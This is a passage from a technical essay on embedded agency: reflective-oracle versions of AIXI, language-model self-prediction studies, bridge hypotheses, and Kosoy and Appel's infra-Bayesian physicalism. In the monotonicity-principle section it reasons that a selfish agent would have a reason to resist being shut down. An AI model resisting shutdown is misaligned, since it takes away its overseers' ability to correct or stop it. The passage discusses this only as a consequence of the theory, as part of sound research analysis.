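A more thorough repair uses a class of hypotheses that includes the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues do this with reflective oracles, as does Wyeth (2025) in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. These oracles answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each hypothesis is a machine that can consult the oracle and generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The mixture over these machines is itself such a machine, and so is an agent that plans with it. If the agent's surroundings are computable, the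 true universe is therefore in the class, and the ordinary convergence theorem applies.

Wyeth calls the mixture reflective oracle Solomonoff induction and the agent self-reflective AIXI. The agent looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model for everything after that, much as Self-AIXI does. He prefers this to full planning, which assumes that the agent will control all its later actions. His example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in because it plans as if it will behave properly. Suppose that cleaning a room is worth 10 points, that the robot instead causes 20 points of damage half the time, and that staying outside is worth nothing. A full planner values entering at 10. A robot that has learned from its record values it at $0.5\times10-0.5\times20=-5$ and stays out.

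An agent using the embedded best response of Meulemans and colleagues also plans as if it controlled all its later actions, so it would make AIXI's mistake. They also describe versions in which the agent plans only $k$ steps ahead and then relies on its self-model. Such an agent can account for its own malfunctions only if they happen after those $k$ steps.

But relying on the self-model can also keep an agent from testing it, as with the Self-AIXI robot that never entered the room. In Wyeth's version, an agent that could easily swim to a nearby island may stay ashore because it isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent almost certain it will keep choosing the same way must be nearly optimal. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take.

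Catt and colleagues had avoided this problem for Self-AIXI by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Meulemans and colleagues report that mixtures with a Solomonoff prior don't meet that condition. They can drop the condition if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, with no upper limit, and its calculations become more and more accurate. A long enough plan includes the swimming, so this would get the swimmer into the water, but it would also send the robot back into the radiation.

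With a reflective oracle, the difference between one mixture and two is smaller than the twin-robot example suggests. Wyeth points out that if Self-AIXI's two classes contain everything a machine with the oracle can compute, they also contain the two halves of the joint mixture. One is a policy that predicts actions exactly as the joint self-model would, and the other is an environment that predicts percepts exactly as the joint environment model would. If each has a weight of one in a thousand, the separate mixtures together give any history at least a millionth of the probability that the joint mixture gives it, so their extra loss is at most about 20 bits over the agent's whole life. The reverse also holds, with a different constant. A joint prior therefore gives an agent a head start in learning about links between itself and its world, but an agent with rich enough separate priors can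 catch up.

Wyeth also considers what would happen if such an agent read its own source code and became sure of its next decision. The agent's mixture never gives a finite history a probability of zero, so the agent never has to divide by zero. But he leaves open what happens to its judgement as the probability of some action gets extremely small, which is the case in which the agent with the two bills went wrong.

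### The Reflective Universal Inductor

A reflective oracle can assign any predictions to a machine that never finishes, which doesn't fit well with Solomonoff's idea. Suppose a mixture gives weight 0.6 to a machine that outputs 1 and 0.4 to a machine that runs forever without output. The mixture's probability of a 1 can then be anything from 0.6 to 1, and neither evidence nor simplicity determines where in that range it falls.

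Meulemans and colleagues designed a different oracle to avoid this. It answers questions about one predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is a Bayesian mixture over machines that can consult this same oracle. Given a bit $b$, a history $h$ and a threshold $p$, the oracle answers whether the inductor gives $b$ a probability above $p$ after $h$. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below $p$ and may answer at random when the probability equals $p$. In the example above, the inductor assigns probability 0.6 to 1 and probability zero to 0, and the machine that never answers contributes nothing.

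The definition is circular because the oracle reports on a mixture of machines whose behaviour depends on the oracle. Suppose one machine, with a weight of 0.9, queries the oracle about whether the inductor gives 1 a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The other machines, with a total weight of 0.1, output 1 with probability 0.8. If the oracle always answered yes, the inductor's probability of a 1 would be 0.08, and if it always answered no, that probability would be 0.98. Both answers would be false. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes about 53 per cent of the time. The first machine then outputs 1 about 47 per cent of the time, and the inductor's probability is $0.9\times0.467+0.1\times0.8=0.5$, the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random.

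Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists for every suitable prior, including Solomonoff's. They also prove that the inductor's predictions converge to the truth in every universe that one of its machines can generate. They don't know whether the oracle for a given prior is unique.

The inductor isn't computable. If it were, a program could always print the bit to which the inductor gave the lower probability, and the inductor would never learn this computable sequence, contrary to the convergence theorem. Some version might still have the weaker property of being limit-computable, as one reflective oracle is known to be, but the existence theorem doesn't settle this.

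The new oracle also has two practical disadvantages. First, all agents that use it must have the same prior, which a reflective oracle doesn't require. Second, before producing each bit, a machine must set a limit on how many times it will consult the oracle. An agent under this rule can plan any fixed number of steps ahead but can't calculate the best policy for an infinite future, so it can't compute the embedded best response. Meulemans and colleagues present the inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles and leave combining the advantages of both to later work.

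### Do language models predict themselves?

Meulemans and colleagues regard their agent as an idealised model of systems built on language models, which also predict actions and observations in a single stream. The resemblance is limited, because a trained network has no explicit list of universes to reweight, and nobody has shown that it meets anything like the grain-of-truth condition.

In one sense a language model predicts itself perfectly, because it writes by sampling from its own predictions, so its forecast of its next word is also its policy. Predicting what it would do in a hypothetical situation, and doing so better than an outsider with the same evidence, is harder. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to some prompt would be. They then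 trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. Models lost their advantage in predicting themselves on more complex tasks.

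A different model is an imperfect comparison, because it may fail simply by being unlike the model it has to predict. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models questions about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences and words. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of such an advantage.

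The two results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models without such training. An embedded Bayesian agent also learns about itself from a record of its behaviour, so the experiment by Binder and colleagues is closer to the theory. But neither experiment tested whether a model revises its forecast of another system after learning its own next action, and revises it more when the other system is a copy, which cooperation between copies depends on.

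## An agent that looks for its own program in the physical world

A robot can have its full source code and a correct theory of physics and still not know which part of the world runs that code. The theory describes particles or fields but does not specify which of them make up the robot. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself "naturalised induction". The universes in the previous section are already expressed as streams of the agent's actions and percepts, but a physical theory needs an extra rule to connect it to what the agent sees.

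### What Cai sees

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), a post that presents Yudkowsky's ideas, illustrates the problem with a toy agent called Cai. Cai receives four colours at a time, each cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). It has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai believes it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are white, grey or black and change by fixed rules. It believes the four colours show, in order, the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

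Two hypotheses fit the data:

- Hypothesis A: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Grey tiles swap shades with their white neighbours. However, a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third.
- Hypothesis B: grey tiles swap shades with their white neighbours, and nothing else changes. The colours are as in A, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

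They disagree about the present state of the grid:

```
Hypothesis A              Hypothesis B
white  white  grey        grey   white  grey
white  Cai    white       white  Cai    white
black  black  black       black  black  black
```

They also disagree about the future. Applying the rules once more gives CYCM under A and CMCM under B.

The part of each hypothesis that connects tiles to colours is a bridge hypothesis. A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics, so an agent that prefers simple explanations has to weigh the two against each other. If Cai did not penalize complicated bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some experience. If Cai allowed only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

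An agent also needs bridges to its own hardware. An AI that put itself under a microscope might find transistors with positive or negative voltages, but it would have to work out which voltage it experiences as a 1. The programmers could write in the answer as an axiom, but they aren't certain of it, and the agent couldn't correct the axiom if it were wrong.

### Whether the agent needs its whole source code

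A footnote to the post repeats the objection that a complete self-description leads to an infinite regress. A commenter offered the quine as a counterexample, and others pointed out that a quine leaves out the program's running state.

Another commenter, cousin_it, then described how an agent using updateless decision theory could do without explicit bridge hypotheses if it had a quined description of itself. For each program that might compute the whole world, the agent tries to prove what would follow from each mapping of inputs to outputs. To find such a proof, it may have to notice that certain transistors in the world carry out the same mapping as its program. It would then have located itself, and perhaps several copies, as a by-product of working out what its choices lead to. However, its utility function has to refer to the basic constituents of the world, and nobody knows how to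 define a paperclip in those terms.

One reader asked whether the agent needed its exact code, since people have inexact and partly false models of themselves. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, yet people can find themselves in a description of the world if someone points them to roughly the right place. The reply was that a method that worked from partial knowledge would be welcome, but nobody knew how to write it down mathematically, and human intuition is probably only an approximation to it. The reader suspected that exact code might just make it easier to prove things about agents, but wouldn't have been surprised by a proof that something equally complete was necessary.

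Nobody in the exchange offered such a proof, and the human example is good evidence that partial knowledge is often enough in practice. Exact code makes the theory easier because the agent can ask whether something in the world computes the same function as its program. With a rough description, it would also need a rule for how close a match has to be.

### Why bridge rules are a problem for AIXI

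In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) start from an agent that knows its exact code. They want to avoid bridge rules because these rules make the true hypothesis much longer than the laws of physics, which undermines the case for preferring short hypotheses.

Suppose someone throws a towel over an AIXI agent's camera. The hypothesis "when every pixel is black, the strength of electromagnetism doubles" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics plus a bridge rule, because "every pixel is black" is easy to state in terms of the agent's observations. A law of nature that had to describe the camera in terms of atoms would be much longer. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count that existence as evidence for a theory that explains it, such as evolution.

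Kosoy and Appel argue that a long bridge rule can be a much bigger problem for an agent that has to act than for one that only predicts. A bridge rule of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 bits to a Solomonoff predictor's loss. But an agent that gets a reward only for entering a secret password of $n$ bits may need $2^n$ attempts, or about a million for 20 bits.

### Sets of probability distributions

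Their agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel had developed for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. The theory replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent judges an action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains the reason with a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the agent has no correct hypothesis about the odd ones. Suppose the even bits are 1 nine times in ten and the odd bits are 1 a third of the time. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses, one that every bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and the other that every bit is a fair coin toss. The first is right about the even bits but predicts the odd ones so badly that its total log loss is about 0.7 bits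 per pair higher than the second's. The Bayesian therefore comes to favor the second hypothesis, which is wrong about the even bits too.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be "even bits are 1 with probability 0.9, and odd bits may do anything". A ticket that pays a dollar if the next even bit is 1 is then worth 90 cents. A ticket on the next odd bit is worth nothing, whichever value it bets on, because in the worst case it loses. This caution guarantees that if the true distribution is one the hypothesis allows, the agent can expect to do at least as well as it calculated. Averaging over the possibilities doesn't guarantee this. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, and Kosoy and Appel's agent has this kind of uncertainty about what programs output, including its own.

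### Which programs a universe runs

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a joint belief about physics and computation. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical histories, expressed in terms that can differ between hypotheses, such as atoms or quantum fields. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of ways to assign an output to every program on a finite list. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four elements, only one of which is mathematically correct. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$ in $\Gamma \times \Phi$. If a computer is about to display a program's output, for example, $\Theta$ allows "the output is 0 and the screen shows 0" but not "the output is 0 and the screen shows 1".

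The bridge transform uses such links to determine which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. The transform adds a third item, $\alpha$, which is the set of assignments in $\Gamma$ that the physical facts leave open, so $y$ must belong to $\alpha$. A distribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ is in the transform of $\Theta$ if

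$$\mathrm{pr}\;\chi\;(s\times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta\quad\text{for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

Reading from the right, $(s\times\mathrm{id})_*$ changes the programs' outputs from $y$ to $s(y)$, $\chi$ discards the cases in which $s(y)$ isn't in $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$. The result must still be something that $\Theta$ allows. (Because $\chi$ discards cases, the sets have to include distributions whose total is below one.)

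Kosoy's example is an agent that sees a red room and decides which arm to raise. The list contains one program, the agent's own code with the input "red room", and its output is "left" or "right". Here are three universes, with invented numbers:

| Universe | Chance that the left arm goes up if the program outputs "left" | Chance if it outputs "right" | Least probability that the universe runs the program |
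|---|---|---|---|
| A working robot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A faulty robot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A machine that tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first universe, a raised left arm is possible only if the output is "left". The physical facts therefore determine the output, $\alpha$ contains only "left", and the universe is running the program. In the third, the arm's position is compatible with either output, so $\alpha$ can contain both and the program need not be running. In the second, the two columns share a probability of 0.2 for the left arm and 0.1 for the right. This shared 0.3 is the same whatever the program outputs, and subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove this formula for any universe with one program and two possible outputs.

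If the universe runs the agent's code on the input "red room", the agent sees a red room. The agent can therefore derive what a physical theory predicts it will see without a separate rule that connects atoms to its camera. The number of copies makes no difference, and Kosoy argues that it isn't even well defined, since a computer that performs every step twice to catch errors could count as one copy or two.

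The method wouldn't work with single distributions. Suppose the hypothesis about the coin-tossing machine gave the program a probability of exactly one half of outputting "left". Changing every "right" to "left" would raise that probability to one, which the hypothesis doesn't allow, so the transform would wrongly count the machine as running the program. In general, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis makes every program count as running.

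### Choosing a policy

The agent tries to minimise a loss function that depends only on $y$, what programs output, and $\alpha$, which of them the universe runs. This deals with cousin_it's difficulty about paperclips. The programmer chooses a theory of physics in which paperclips are easy to define, and the agent wants the universe to run computations of that physics that contain many paperclips. Its values then stay the same when it discovers a deeper theory, but it has to value a simulated paperclip as much as a real one.

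To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its program's outputs follow that policy, and calculates the expected loss in the worst of them. It picks the policy with the lowest such loss. Suppose the loss is 0 if the agent sees a green room and 1 otherwise, and that in the working robot's universe, raising the left arm opens the door to a green room. The agent gives that universe a weight of 0.01 and the coin-tossing machine's universe 0.99. In the machine's universe, the agent's program may not be running, so the loss is 1 whatever it decides. The total is $0.01\times0+0.99\times1=0.99$ for "left" and 1 for "right", so the agent raises its left arm. Universes without the agent add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect its choice.

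Because $\Theta$ leaves the program's output open, the agent can consider "right" without conditioning on something it believes impossible. The agents that chose five dollars over ten went wrong because they conditioned on something they believed impossible.

Someone might run the agent's code with false memories. If the agent also chose on behalf of such copies, it could never trust its memory or learn from it. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy to a history only if the universe also ran the program on every earlier part of that history and the program chose the actions recorded there. They call this definition tentative.

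The agent gets its code by quining and could then search all policies by brute force. AIXI can't serve as a model here because it is incomputable and has no finite source code to look for.

### Why the agent can't wish that a program weren't running

The last column of the table gives only a lower limit because the transform never rules out that a program is running. A description in terms of atoms might leave out finer structure that runs more programs. The agent plans for the worst case, so it assumes that any program it dislikes is running, whatever it does. Suppose a program that simulates torture has a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst-case loss is 10 whatever the agent does, so the agent won't give up anything to prevent the torture.

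Kosoy and Appel call the resulting restriction the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never increase the loss. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room or a green one, seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome, so it has a reason to resist being shut down, while an unselfish agent can never consider a world worse than nothing.

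Most people think that some worlds are worse than nothing, and Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel offer four replies, starting with the one they find most plausible:

1. People aren't perfect physicalists, and their preferences may need a separate theory of agents that see themselves as special in a physical universe.
2. The formalism is wrong somewhere.
3. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so someone who seems to prefer death may be giving some weight to an afterlife.
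4. The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

The third reply is strained, because people can wish that a world full of suffering had never existed without expecting anything to take its place. Kosoy and Appel also argue that an AI following the principle might do little harm in practice, since it would usually gain nothing by creating a bad world. But they note that an AI serving several users might give each a separate world, and Alice's might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob.

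*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the fault lies in planning for the worst case. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes that places it has never observed, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of this torture but none of the ice cream. If one more identical copy makes things hardly any worse, the agent accepts the trade. An ordinary Bayesian would see no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream. A reply to the post points out that the argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Kosoy and Appel's theory allows this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world, but nobody knows whether a theory of this kind has to allow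 it.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts from the cases where the physical facts settle as little as possible about what programs output. For the coin-tossing machine, only the case where $\alpha$ contains both outputs remains, so the agent can be sure that the machine isn't running its program. The agent can also prefer that a program not run. Under any hypothesis, an output still can't be certain unless the universe computes it. For instance, $7\times9=63$ can't be certain in a universe where nobody has ever done the calculation or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

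Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 but set it aside because it conflicted with moving to more detailed descriptions and because they expected it to make learning harder. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the new transform always produces a valid hypothesis and that applying it to a valid hypothesis changes nothing. Neither result addresses whether the transform makes learning harder.

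### What the theorems cover

The 2021 theorems cover finite sets of programs and physical states over a fixed time horizon. They show that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis and becomes more informative as the hypothesis does. They also show that a policy has the same expected loss as in the older theory if the world has a sharp boundary between agent and environment and nothing simulates the agent elsewhere.

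Kosoy and Appel didn't prove that the agent learns. Kosoy told Filan she thought a first result would be that if a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. Kosoy and Appel also left open how to define a Solomonoff-type prior over physical hypotheses. Whether the agent could run on a real computer depends on which prior is used. Kosoy expects a limited version of the Solomonoff prior to be computable but to need a lot of computing power, and much simpler priors may be practical.

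A year after publication, she reported little progress on the open problems but no new faults. She has also sketched an account of quantum mechanics. It gives every measurable quantity a definite value, with the usual probabilities, but does not specify how these values are correlated. In the worst case for the agent, the universe runs as few programs as those probabilities allow. She believes this reproduces the normal predictions, but as of 2022 she had fully worked it out only for some simple special cases.

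Kosoy and Appel originally listed uncertainty about the agent's source code among the problems to solve, but later added that quining might make solving it unnecessary. Quining would be enough if the programmers gave the agent a correct copy of its code. If the copy were slightly wrong, the agent would be looking for a program that perhaps nothing in the universe runs, unless its hypotheses also linked that program's outputs to the outputs of its real program. An agent that had to infer its code from experience, as the gauguine does, would have the same problem until it guessed correctly.
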